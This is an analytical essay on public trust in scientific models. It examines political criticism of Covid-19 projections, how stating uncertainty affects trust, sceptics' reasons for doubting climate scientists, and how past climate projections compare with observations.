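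Two of the treatments touch on whether scientists should be open about their values. In one, the oceanographer Erik van Sebille explains the harm that climate change does and how much he cares about preventing it. That could reassure readers who share his concern and confirm the suspicions of those who think that scientists who care have an agenda. The average effect might then be close to zero even though both groups changed their minds, so the organisers' planned comparison of Democrats and Republicans will be more informative than the overall result.

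The other is a quiz called "Which Type of Climate Scientist Are You?" *Questionnaire*, the document with the full texts, includes a question about an energy company that offers to fund research. Turning the money down to protect one's independence earns two points for integrity, and accepting it with full disclosure earns one. A sceptic could fairly ask why the quiz has no question about a grant from a government department or an environmental foundation. The quiz's writers evidently agree with him that funding can bias research, but disagree about which funders to worry about.

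Earlier attempts to raise trust in climate scientists are modestly encouraging. According to the plan, people rated climate scientists as more skilled after reading about the field's long history, and trusted a fictional climate scientist more when the scientist admitted the limits of their knowledge. But in the study that Dolan describes, brief messages designed for American conservatives didn't change their trust in scientists.

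A text in the megastudy describes trust in climate scientists as "strong" because 76 per cent of Americans have at least some. That matches Pew's 2022 survey, in which 54 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of trust and 22 per cent had "some". A less sympathetic writer could report just as accurately from the same survey that 45 per cent had no more than some trust. Readers who came across that figure later might feel that the first message had manipulated them.

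### The sceptics' reasons

In May 2023, Pew interviewed 32 Americans who did not see climate change as a top priority or as mainly caused by humans. Pew chose them for those views, so their answers can't show how common their reasons are. Two called climate change a hoax. Most of the others respected climate scientists' expertise and trusted them more than the news media. They wanted facts from the scientists but suspected they were getting opinions shaped by the scientists' politics or funders.

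Money came up repeatedly. A man in his thirties had "a fair amount of confidence" in scientists but thought they would favour whoever paid for their research: "They don't want to bite the hand that feeds them". The megastudy's text on funding includes figures that address this concern. The American government spent $10.6 billion on climate and clean-energy research in 2024, compared with $52.5 billion on biomedical research. The median environmental scientist earns about $80,000 a year, and the scientists who write the US National Climate Assessment are not paid for that work.

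These figures address a charge of greed, but the man's worry was that researchers depend on their funders, and a researcher can depend completely on a small grant. A case where the funder wanted the opposite answer would be more relevant, and another of the megastudy's texts describes one. According to that text, oil companies employed climate scientists in the 1970s and 1980s, and those at one of the largest companies forecast global warming accurately and warned its executives about it. The text is meant to persuade and ends with advice on whom to trust, but this fact counts against the view that government money produced the result.

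Insurance companies are a weaker case. They use climate projections to set premiums and lose money if the projections are badly wrong, but an insurer might welcome a projection that justified charging more, at least until a competitor undercut it.

Several interviewees reacted to the way people talk about the climate. A man in his twenties said that "people who are alarmist tend to want really drastic policies", which made him doubt the rest of what they said. His suspicion resembles the rational distrust of someone who always expects to hear an alarm. But interviewees often had politicians and the media in mind. One man recalled John Kerry and other senators saying in 2009 that the polar ice would be gone within about five years. If he remembered correctly, that is a good reason to discount what senators say about the climate. It counts against a climate model only if the model projected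 something similar.

Other sceptics say that the scientific world silences dissent. Marc Morano, who runs the sceptical website Climate Depot, told the Houston radio station KTRH that people had become more doubtful about the climate "because of what they lived through first-hand in COVID", when he believes the authorities suppressed scientists who questioned the official line (*Temperature Check*, 2023). Pew's figures partly support him. Confidence that scientists understand the causes and remedies was four to six points lower in 2023 than before the pandemic, but confidence that they understand whether climate change is happening was back at its 2016 level. The surveys can't show that Covid was responsible, and the decline came after 2021, when Americans had already lived through a year of lockdowns and arguments about them.

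Morano says that people know "instinctively" that not all climate scientists agree. Some do disagree, but the public overestimated how many. The great majority of these scientists accept that humans are the main cause of recent warming, yet in 2016 only 27 per cent of Americans thought that almost all climate scientists held this view. Even among liberal Democrats, the figure was 55 per cent.

The best-supported objection concerns scientists' politics. A man in his fifties, who had great confidence in science but less in people with an ideology, said that "Science can be written to have the results you want". Times Higher Education's *Science too driven by political causes, third of UK voters fear* (2026) reports that the research group More in Common found 29 per cent of British voters think science is too driven by social and political causes. The same research suggests that scientists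 lean left. Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, says that 65 per cent of the scientists polled belonged to two left-leaning groups, "Progressive Activists" and the "Incrementalist Left", compared with 33 per cent of other Britons.

Those were scientists of all kinds, in one country, so the figure for climate modellers could be higher or lower. It also describes how scientists see the world, not what they do at work. Left-wing and right-wing physicists have to use the same law of conservation of energy. But modellers must choose how to represent clouds, and people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. In a group where nearly everyone would find a low estimate of warming surprising or unwelcome, an error that lowered the estimate would probably get more attention than one that raised it, even if everyone were honest.

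If this happened often, the errors that modellers later found should mostly have exaggerated the warming. But Douglas Maraun, a climate scientist at the University of Graz, explains in his contribution to the megastudy that models had underestimated the rise in European summer temperatures because they did not account properly for changes in air pollution. One example, from a text meant to build trust, can't settle whether there is a slant overall. A modelling group could answer the objection better by asking a colleague who expects less warming to pick the settings most likely to push the result upwards, and then publishing how far the projection moves when those settings change.

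## How political criticism and stated uncertainty changed trust in pandemic projections

In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters lost the most trust in *Nature* when its endorsement of Joe Biden surprised them. Political criticism of epidemic models may also do more damage to trust when it is surprising. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020, while states were deciding how quickly to reopen. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), they report that criticism from Democratic politicians undermined trust more than criticism from Republicans did. They also found that playing down a projection's uncertainty could increase support temporarily, but that the gain might not last if the projection changed.

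### Governors, a senator and the models

Kreps and Kriner showed people various messages about Covid-19 models, then measured their support for science in general and for using the models to guide decisions about lockdowns and reopening.

Some messages identified the critics only by party. People read that "some Democratic Governors have questioned the accuracy" of the models, or that some Republican governors had. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) reports that the Democratic version lowered support for science and the Republican version did little harm. Among Democrats, reading about Republican critics raised support for science and for using the models.

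Other messages quoted real politicians. After people read a statement in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged the models, support for using them to guide reopening fell by 13 per cent, and support for science fell too. A statement by John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, had little effect. Support for the science from Republican governors who had broken with their party also had little effect.

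Kreps and Kriner also tested messages that stressed the worst outcomes and ignored the uncertainty. *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), Cornell's summary of the research, cites an article in *The Atlantic* that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". Such messages raised support for using models by 21 per cent, mainly among less scientifically literate people. But news that scientists had reversed their projections could shrink the gain or even reduce trust in science.

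Cornell's summary doesn't specify whether the 13 and the 21 are percentages or percentage points. If 60 per cent of people had supported using the models, a 13 per cent fall would leave support at 52 per cent, and a 13-point fall would leave it at 47. A 21 per cent rise from 60 would bring it to 73, and a 21-point rise to 81. Either way, both effects are large for one short message.

Supporting the use of a model is different from believing its output. Lower support also doesn't show that people had come to see the projections as opinion, since they may just have thought the projections were inaccurate.

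### Why a Democratic critic counted for more

Kriner's explanation is that people expect Republicans to criticise the models, so they learn little when one does. A Democrat who does so goes against his own party, so people assume he has a reason.

Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be good or bad. She expects a Republican politician to criticise it with probability 0.9 if it is bad and 0.8 if it is good, because he dislikes lockdowns anyway. For a Democrat, she puts the probabilities at 0.3 and 0.05. After the Republican criticises the model, the probability that it is bad becomes

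0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 per cent,

and after the Democrat does so it becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05) = 86 per cent.

The Democrat's criticism strongly affects the listener's trust in the model because she thinks he is six times as likely to criticize a bad model as a good one. Surprise alone would not have this effect, because a politician who attacked one model in twenty at random would also surprise her, but she would learn nothing from his criticism about whether the model was bad.

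By the same reasoning, a Republican who backs the model should increase trust in it. If every Republican either criticises or backs the model, a Republican has a 0.2 chance of backing a good model and a 0.1 chance of backing a bad one. His support should therefore raise a person's confidence that the model is good from 50 to 67 per cent. Kreps and Kriner found hardly any such effect. People may have dismissed the Republican governors who backed the model as moderates who would have backed any model, or they may give more weight to bad news about a source than to good news. Kriner's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for everything he and Kreps found.

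Party loyalty could explain some of the rest. Democrats may have followed Cuomo because he was on their side, and trusted the models more because Republicans were attacking them. If that is the main reason, most of the 13 per cent drop should have come from Democrats. If people trusted Cuomo because he was speaking against his party's position, he should have persuaded Republicans too, although many may already have trusted the models too little for their trust to fall much further. Neither Cornell's summary nor Dolan's article breaks the drop down by party.

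One more Republican attack on the models may also have had little effect because Americans had already been hearing such attacks for weeks by May 2020. An experimenter could test this with a new model that no politician had yet criticised. Kriner thought the results might differ a few months later, when the science of Covid-19 had perhaps become even more political.

Cuomo and Cornyn differed in experience as well as party. Cuomo was running the state with the worst early outbreak and had used projections to plan for hospital beds, so he was better placed to judge their faults than a senator from Texas. The messages about unnamed governors didn't depend on one man's experience or reputation, so they are stronger evidence that party matters.

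Opponents of lockdown saw the value of a critic like Cuomo. TheBlaze's *NY Gov. Andrew Cuomo admits that all the COVID-19 projections* quotes him saying of the early national experts and their models that "they were all wrong". A Rasmussen Reports article condemning the lockdowns introduced the same remark with "Even New York Governor Andrew Cuomo now admits". The word "even" encourages readers to reason as Kriner describes. But Cuomo was explaining why he would no longer predict when New York could reopen, and he counted himself among those who had failed. Kriner warns that Democrats can unintentionally lower trust in science this way.

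### Distrust in March 2020

Many Americans were sceptical about Covid-19 before any governor had criticised the models. *A darkening spring* (Priniski and Holyoak, 2022) analysed survey answers from 628 people on 13 March 2020, three days before the Imperial team released *Report 9*, and from 1,610 people in April and May. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as that Covid-19 "is no more severe than the flu". The researchers then estimated how strongly various beliefs were associated with taking the virus seriously, holding the other beliefs constant. A negative number in the table means that people who held the belief more strongly took the virus less seriously.

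| Belief | March | April and May |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of Democratic politicians | −0.61 | −0.41 |
| Fear of a Covid-19 vaccine | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| Distrust of large medical organisations | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Distrust of the media | −0.09 | Not asked |
| Wish to reopen the economy | Not asked | −0.26 |
| Conservative views on social issues | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Conservatives were more sceptical overall, but being conservative made no detectable difference once Priniski and Holyoak controlled for the other beliefs. They conclude that distrust of Democratic politicians and distrust of medical science drove the early scepticism, and that ideology mattered mainly because conservatives were more likely to have this distrust.

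The first number in the table probably overstates the influence of distrust. One item on the scale for distrust of Democratic politicians was "Some politicians are making a big deal out of COVID-19 for political gain". Anyone who thinks the virus is no worse than flu already has a reason to agree, because they would think alarmed politicians are exaggerating. The surveys also measured distrust and scepticism at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

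Priniski and Holyoak argue that scepticism had become part of a wider web of beliefs by April, because more beliefs predicted it then than in March. They may be right, but the April survey had more than twice as many people, which makes weak links easier to detect, and it added questions about the economy. The estimates for vaccine fears and medical organisations rose, but their margins of error overlap with those from March.

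Although neither survey asked about models, the results suggest one reason Cuomo's remark was so useful to the models' opponents. People who believe that Democrats exaggerate the virus for political gain will discount a projection when a Democratic governor promotes it. When he calls the projections wrong, they can't dismiss that as exaggeration, so they have more reason to believe him.

People can also trust the science and distrust the politicians who use it. In *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, a British survey, most respondents reported moderate trust in the government on public health, and some said they had great trust in scientific evidence rather than in the government. About nine in ten thought governments were responsible for making sure the public knew how modelling informed policy.

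### A range or a vague warning

Modellers who explain how they reached a figure must also decide how much doubt to admit. Nguyen wants them to state their doubt openly, but critics may then use it against them. Several experiments have tested how admitting doubt affects trust, and the results depend a good deal on the wording.

In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

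*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2020 experiment that used the same three formats with 2,309 British adults and figures from Imperial College's modelling. Some people read that about 555 people a day had died of Covid-19 in the past week, and others read that about 591 a day were expected to die in the coming week. The table shows average trust in the number on a seven-point scale.

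| What people read | Van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | Kerr and colleagues, British deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A single figure | 4.52 | 4.12 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| The figure and a vague warning | 3.51 | 3.76 |

The range did not significantly change trust in either experiment, while the vague warning clearly reduced it. This response is reasonable because the unemployment range went only about 5 per cent either side of the estimate, but readers who see only "somewhat higher or lower" cannot know that and may imagine something much worse.

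The pattern held fairly well elsewhere. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague warning lowered it by 0.55. They also surveyed 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment on the live *BBC News* website. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9 per cent, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version thought the figure less certain but trusted it just as much.

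Kerr and colleagues also surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries, including China, Japan, Mexico and Sweden, in the first months of the pandemic. Everyone read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague warning lowered it by 0.26. The effects were similar in nearly every country, although the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

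Stating uncertainty had less effect on trust in the people behind a number. In the 12 countries, a vague warning lowered that trust by only 0.12 points and a range had no significant effect. In the British experiment, neither had a significant effect. This is the best evidence that stating uncertainty doesn't make readers see a figure as an opinion, though it is indirect because nobody asked them to label the figure as fact or opinion. If readers had started to treat the number of deaths as somebody's personal view, they would probably have judged that person differently too. They seem instead to have treated it as a less precise estimate.

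The British experiment also provides weak evidence against the idea that people trust projections less because they treat predictions as opinions. Participants who saw a single figure thought the forecast for the coming week was less certain than the estimate for the past week, but they trusted it no less. This evidence is limited because a one-week forecast is far easier to check than a projection of what would happen without a lockdown, and participants weren't told that the figures came from Imperial College.

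Some of the trust may have survived because people didn't take in the uncertainty and remembered only the middle number, even when they were given a range. Imperial's forecast for the coming week ranged from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day, yet people who saw that range thought the forecast no more uncertain than did people who saw only the figure of 591. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of the unemployment range had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Calling it "an estimated" figure didn't make it seem uncertain at all.

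Kreps and Kriner got a less encouraging result. According to Kerr and colleagues, people who saw an estimate of future Covid-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists in general less than people who saw a single number. Kreps and Kriner's paper concluded that a range "comes at a cost of eroding public confidence", but in Cornell's summary, Kreps says that leaders can acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. Both statements can be true if the effect depends on the wording. The studies also measured different things, since Kerr and colleagues asked about a particular number and the people who produced it rather than scientists in general. And in the United States in 2020, a wide range of projected deaths may have reminded people of a political argument that was less heated in Britain.

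### When the range itself may be wrong

A range shows readers how far off the figure might be, but not how far to trust the range itself. CovidSim's range of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths, for example, did not account for what Nguyen calls model uncertainty.

The closest experiment is about climate predictions. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) gave 1,174 American adults a prediction that the sea would rise about four feet over the next century. Some also read a worst case of seven feet, and others read both the worst case and a best case of one foot. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), giving both cases raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with giving the single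 figure. Adding only the worst case brought no such increase.

Half of the participants also read that storm surges, in which storms push the sea inland, could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". Among those participants, the share with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the single figure. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe takes this to mean that stating too much uncertainty backfires.

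The sentence about storms also made the forecast more frightening, so people may have disliked the alarm rather than the uncertainty. It mentioned only ways things could turn out worse, much like the worst case that had failed to raise trust on its own. A sentence saying that the damage could be greater or smaller than expected would separate the two explanations. The storm sentence also told people that scientists couldn't calculate the damage, not that the predicted range of one to seven feet of sea level rise might be wrong.

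Modellers can sometimes turn that second kind of doubt into a number. Suppose a model's range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure if the model is sound. Let m be the probability that it is sound, and c the chance that the range contains the true figure anyway if it isn't. Then

P(true figure inside the range) = 0.9 × m + c × (1 − m).

If m is 0.7 and c is 0.3, the answer is 72 per cent. The modeller can then say that the range has about a 7 in 10 chance of being right, much as the IPCC used its judgement to downgrade its range for warming. Nobody can measure m precisely, but a reader can use a 7 in 10 chance to judge how far to rely on the range, which is hard to do with "the model may be wrong". The experiments on vague warnings suggest that readers would trust the numerical version more, though they tested doubts about a figure, not a range.

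A vague warning about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people ignore a projection. *How do Americans want elections to be run during the COVID-19 crisis?* (Kousser, Hill and Lockhart, 2021) describes an April 2020 survey of 5,612 eligible American voters, some of whom read real projections by Imperial College or the University of Washington, with neither institution named. Both versions began by saying that "no one can be certain" how the outbreak would progress. Among people who saw no projection, 35.2 per cent preferred to vote by post in November, compared with 42.2 per cent of those who read that a new surge could peak in November or December if social distancing ended in early autumn.

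But it was almost as high, at 41.5 per cent, among people who read that the epidemic would peak in April and then decline into the summer. Anyone who believed this projection had little new reason to avoid a polling station in November. Both messages may have worked mostly by reminding people of the virus, rather than through the projections themselves. Everyone who saw a projection also saw the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the projections would have been more persuasive without it.

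### Sceptics and supporters

Opposite reactions to the same caveat can cancel out in an average. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 600 Americans how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were. Each participant then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. Half also read that the evidence was uncertain, and why. A second experiment, with 1,001 people, used the same design for changes in extreme weather.

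Admitting uncertainty lowered people's trust in evidence and its source when the evidence fitted what they already believed, and raised it when the evidence went against their beliefs. This was true of people on both sides of each issue, and admitting uncertainty didn't push their beliefs further apart.

A caveat may therefore reassure hostile readers most and disappoint those who welcomed the projection. Dries and colleagues suggest this happens because a caveat brings unwelcome evidence closer to what a sceptic already thinks and moves welcome evidence further from what a supporter thinks. If so, the sceptic trusts the message more because it contradicts him less, not because he is rewarding the modeller for honesty.

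Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they tested migration figures on people with different views of immigration. People who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less, but a range or a warning affected them in much the same way as everyone else. Dries and colleagues think those messages may not have been controversial enough to produce one. The official figure showed 101,000 more people arriving from the European Union than leaving, but it was the lowest such figure since 2013, so both sides could find something to like in it. A projection of mass deaths that might justify a lockdown seems closer to the vaccine experiment.

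Climate research provides some support for this. Dries and colleagues cite a study in which Republicans in particular had a higher opinion of climate scientists after seeing the IPCC's projections with a 90 per cent range instead of a single average.

Trust may also depend on who raises the doubt. A review by van der Bles and colleagues, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), describes an experiment in which people trusted scientists more after reading news stories where the scientists disclosed the uncertainty in their own research. In another, people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers raised the uncertainty. People tend to find experts who contradict one another less credible than experts who agree that the answer is uncertain. So a team that publishes its own doubts will probably lose less credibility than two teams that publish confident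 but incompatible projections.

### When the projection changes

Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes, but a pandemic projection may change within weeks. Kreps and Kriner's results suggest that the support won by an alarming, confident message is fragile. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found something similar in a randomised trial of vaccine announcements. One announcement gave a single figure for how well a vaccine worked, while the other gave a range and explained the uncertainty. According to Kerr and colleagues, the two did equally well at first, but after people saw conflicting evidence, those who had read the single figure thought the communicator less trustworthy than those who had read the range.

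The uncertain announcement differed in several ways, so the trial can't show whether the range or the explanation caused the effect. Explanation may well help. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of news and social media in Ireland, found that articles explaining why scientific knowledge changes tempered frustration at scientists' inconsistent statements.

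Leaving out the uncertainty gives critics a second complaint. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* notes that some critics of the Imperial model and another influential model objected to both the predictions and the modellers' handling of uncertainty. That second objection can be fair even if a projection turns out to be right, and modellers can prevent it by stating the uncertainty at the start.

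Kerr and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the true figure falls outside the stated range. Readers might still give the modellers some credit for admitting that they could be wrong. But the range might also damage trust in them more than a single figure would have, because a critic could say that they had misjudged even their own uncertainty.

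## How critics use a model's forecasting record

A critic who says that modellers have misjudged their own uncertainty needs to show that the modellers' past projections turned out wrong. This evidence ought to persuade both sides, because the temperature doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. In practice, critics and modellers often disagree about whether the same projections came true, usually because they disagree about what the modellers had claimed.

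### The sceptics' case

Kininmonth (2014), a former head of Australia's National Climate Centre, gives one of the fuller statements of the case against climate models in *Physical Theories and Computer Simulations in Climate Science*. He argues that modellers can get the result they want by choosing among several ways to represent clouds and other small-scale processes, all consistent with what scientists know. They also have to estimate how strongly various influences warmed or cooled the planet in the past, and a convenient estimate will help a model match the twentieth-century record. Projections for the IPCC's 2001 report ranged from 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming by 2100, partly because assumptions about emissions varied and partly because the models themselves gave different results.

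Kininmonth then compares the models with observations. In the models, evaporation rises by less than 2 per cent for each degree of warming, while one satellite study found a rise of about 6 per cent. Evaporation cools the surface, so if the satellite study is right, the models exaggerate the warming. He admits that the satellite estimates may not be reliable enough for this comparison. He also points to the slowdown in surface warming between 1998 and 2012. That argument was stronger in 2014 than it is now, because record warm years followed.

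In February 2026, Vijay Jayaraj of the CO2 Coalition, a group that campaigns against climate policy, criticized climate models in the RealClearMarkets article *With Climate Change, It's Not Science If There's No Doubt*. He cites an analysis by the climate scientist Roy Spencer in which all 39 models showed faster warming than was observed. Jayaraj writes that when a model fails, "an honest scientist discards the model", but the climate establishment "discards the data".

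The sceptics are right that a model's match with the past can be weak evidence. *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Energy Department, gives a good example. Modellers at Germany's Max Planck Institute openly described adjusting their model's clouds so that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 3 °C, which made the model reproduce the recorded warming. Since that record can no longer test the model, a fair test needs projections published before the warming happened.

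### Seventeen old projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) collected 17 projections from between 1970 and 2001. The projections came from papers and IPCC reports that gave both a future global temperature and the carbon dioxide levels it was based on. They left an eighteenth, from 2007, out of the main count because too little time had passed to judge it.

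The researchers compared each projection's rate of warming with five temperature records, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection. A projection passed if the difference between the projected and observed rates could be zero, given a 95 per cent margin of error. Ten of the 17 passed. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

Hausfather and his colleagues then corrected for emissions. Even a model with perfect physics will give the wrong temperature if its emissions scenario is wrong. The correction uses forcing, which is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. For each model and for the real world, they calculated

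implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is roughly how much the Earth would warm by the time carbon dioxide had gradually doubled. It allows a comparison between a model and the real climate even if their emissions differed. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

The best-known case is the climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projection, which he presented to the US Congress. The scenario he thought most plausible gave about 54 per cent more warming than occurred. But forcing in that scenario also rose 27 per cent faster than it really did, mostly because he expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. For the same forcing, his model predicted about a fifth too much warming (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error. Incorrect emissions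 assumptions explain roughly half of the excess, and the model may also have been too sensitive.

The same correction applied to every projection and made one of them do worse, which counts against a sceptic's suspicion that it was a way to rescue failed projections. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell had the temperature about right, but only because the model responded too strongly to a forcing that was too weak. Several other models of the 1970s had the same two errors. They exaggerated the warming by ignoring the time the ocean takes to warm up, and understated it by ignoring every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the success of even the most accurate early projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous".

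The rise from 10 passes to 14 makes the correction look more impressive than it is. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Uncertainty in estimates of past forcing widened the margins of error for the 1970s projections, which made it easier for them to pass. The 17 projections also came from fewer than 17 models, since three were Hansen's 1988 scenarios.

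The 14 projections that matched observations after correction for actual emissions are the better test of whether models respond correctly to greenhouse gases. The 10 that matched without correction are a better guide to how far to trust a published temperature, because that temperature can also be wrong if the projection assumed the wrong emissions.

A forecast of no change is also easy to beat. By the 1990s, anyone could have extended the recent warming in a straight line, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether the models did better than that. The projections of the 1970s are harder to dismiss, because scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades.

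All of this concerns global average surface temperature. A model can get that right and still be wrong about rainfall in India or summers in Iowa. Today's models are also too new for this kind of test.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

One of the three failures after the correction was Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. His other two scenarios used the same model and passed, so the failure probably comes from the comparison rather than the model's physics. The ocean goes on warming for years after forcing levels off, and dividing temperature by forcing then makes the model look too sensitive.

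Gavin Schmidt (2013), in *On mismatches between models and observations*, lists three possible causes of a mismatch. Schmidt is a NASA climate modeller and one of Hausfather's co-authors. The observations may be wrong, the model may be wrong, or the comparison may be unfair. Each can be a sound diagnosis or an excuse:

| Explanation | A sound example | How people misuse it | What would help to settle it |
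|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty observations | A satellite temperature record ignored the satellites' slow loss of height | Doubting only the records that disagree with one's own side | Measurements from a different kind of instrument |
| Faulty model | Arctic sea ice in an older generation of models shrank too slowly | Rejecting a model's every output because of one error | Changing the suspect part and seeing whether the mismatch shrinks |
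| Unfair comparison | Satellites miss low clouds that lie beneath high ones, but models count them | Trying new comparisons until the model passes | Choosing the method before seeing the result |

Schmidt objects to the physicist Richard Feynman's rule that if a theory's prediction "disagrees with experiment it is wrong". A prediction follows from a model and its inputs, and testing it also requires instruments and a method of comparison. If the test fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't identify which. When physicists reported in 2011 that particles had travelled faster than light, nobody abandoned the theory of relativity, and the equipment turned out to be faulty. A reader of Schmidt's post replied that Feynman took accurate observations for granted. That is a fair reading, but checking their accuracy can take years.

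The sceptics' best example of a mismatch between models and observations is in the atmosphere several kilometres above the surface. Christy and colleagues say that every model in the latest generation produced too much warming there between 1979 and 2014. In 2013, Schmidt could point out that satellite records disagreed with each other. Blaming the observations is harder now, because Christy and colleagues compare the models with weather balloon data as well as satellite data. The IPCC also accepts, with medium confidence, that models overestimate the warming of the upper tropical atmosphere by at least 0.1 °C per decade, so the models are probably partly at fault.

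It is less clear what this means for surface warming. Christy and colleagues argue that a model that moves heat upwards incorrectly will also get the surface wrong. But their own evidence shows that the models least sensitive to carbon dioxide match surface warming since 1980 reasonably well. This supports trusting the most sensitive models less rather than discarding all of them.

Christy and colleagues themselves report that the IPCC's latest assessment similarly did not rely on climate simulations to estimate how much doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth. The IPCC gave most weight to a study that estimated 3.1 °C from historical records, evidence from ancient climates and knowledge of individual processes. Christy and colleagues prefer a recalculation that gives 2.2 °C. Jayaraj cites their report as evidence against the climate establishment, but this part of it contradicts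 his claim that the establishment keeps its models and discards the data.

They also found that all 36 models they examined overstated summer warming in the Corn Belt, the farming region of the American Midwest, between 1973 and 2022. They quote two leading modellers, Tim Palmer and Bjorn Stevens, who believe that current models are "not fit for purpose" for many regional uses. The models' record on global temperature therefore gives a farmer in Iowa little reason to trust their local forecasts. But they chose the Corn Belt partly because the mismatch there was one of the largest, and anyone who searches enough regions will find some large errors. In Europe, models understated summer warming.

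Sceptics also choose which observations to use. Christy and colleagues compare the models with a record in which the Northern Hemisphere's winter snow cover is not shrinking, although other records show a decline. They acknowledge the conflict and say it needs more work.

### When the condition never comes true

Hausfather's correction treats a projection as a conditional statement that if forcing rises by a given amount, temperature will rise by a given amount. The Imperial team's projection of 510,000 deaths was also conditional on there being no lockdown. Since Britain did lock down, the actual death toll could neither refute nor confirm it. Critics can fairly object that if supporters credit a low toll to the lockdown and would have blamed a high one on the virus, no outcome could count against the projection.

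Climate modellers can avoid this problem by estimating forcing from measured gas concentrations, without using the temperatures they want to explain. Epidemiologists have only rough measurements of how much people cut their contacts, and often have to infer the change from the same infections and deaths that the model is supposed to predict.

Warming is also roughly proportional to forcing, so a mistake about emissions is easy to correct. If forcing rises 27 per cent too fast in a climate model, the projected warming will be about 27 per cent too high. In an epidemic, however, errors compound over time. Suppose that cases really double every 6.35 days, but a model's cases grow 27 per cent faster and double every 5 days. After 30 days, the model's cases have doubled six times, to 64 for every one at the start. The true number is about 26, so a moderate error about behaviour has more than doubled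 the projection.

Some of *Report 9* can still be compared with events. It projected 510,000 deaths if nothing was done, and 8,700 to 39,000 over two years with on-and-off school closures and distancing. More than 100,000 people in Britain died of Covid-19 in the first year. This toll is not a clean test of either projection, because the government's actions matched neither scenario. A critic who thinks it refutes the first projection as far too high should think it also refutes the second as far too low.

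Modellers could make such tests more informative by keeping an unchanged copy of the code and running it later with the measures the government actually took. They would also need to say beforehand what result would count against the model. This could show whether the model deserved to be trusted on how many people would have died with no lockdown, though it wouldn't show the true number.

### The high-emissions scenario

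A conditional projection can be correct and still mislead if its condition is implausible. Critics say this happened with RCP8.5, the high-emissions scenario behind the IPCC's range of 2.6 to 4.8 °C. RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway, and 8.5 is the forcing in 2100 in watts per square metre, compared with about 2.7 today.

The scenario makes a large difference to what people should expect. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent chance of more than 3 °C of warming under high emissions and a 5 per cent chance under moderate emissions. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should put the overall chance at

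0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5 per cent.

If she gives high emissions only a 2 per cent chance, the answer falls to

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7 per cent.

She has not changed her mind about the climate model at all.

The IPCC did not present its scenarios as forecasts, but many researchers treated one of them, RCP8.5, as a forecast. Christy and colleagues cite a count by Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie, who found about 16,800 papers from 2010 to 2020 that used the scenario. About 4,500 of them linked it to the phrase "business as usual", which suggests that the world was heading toward that outcome unless governments acted. Yet in the scenario, the world burns more coal by the end of the century than could be mined, by some estimates.

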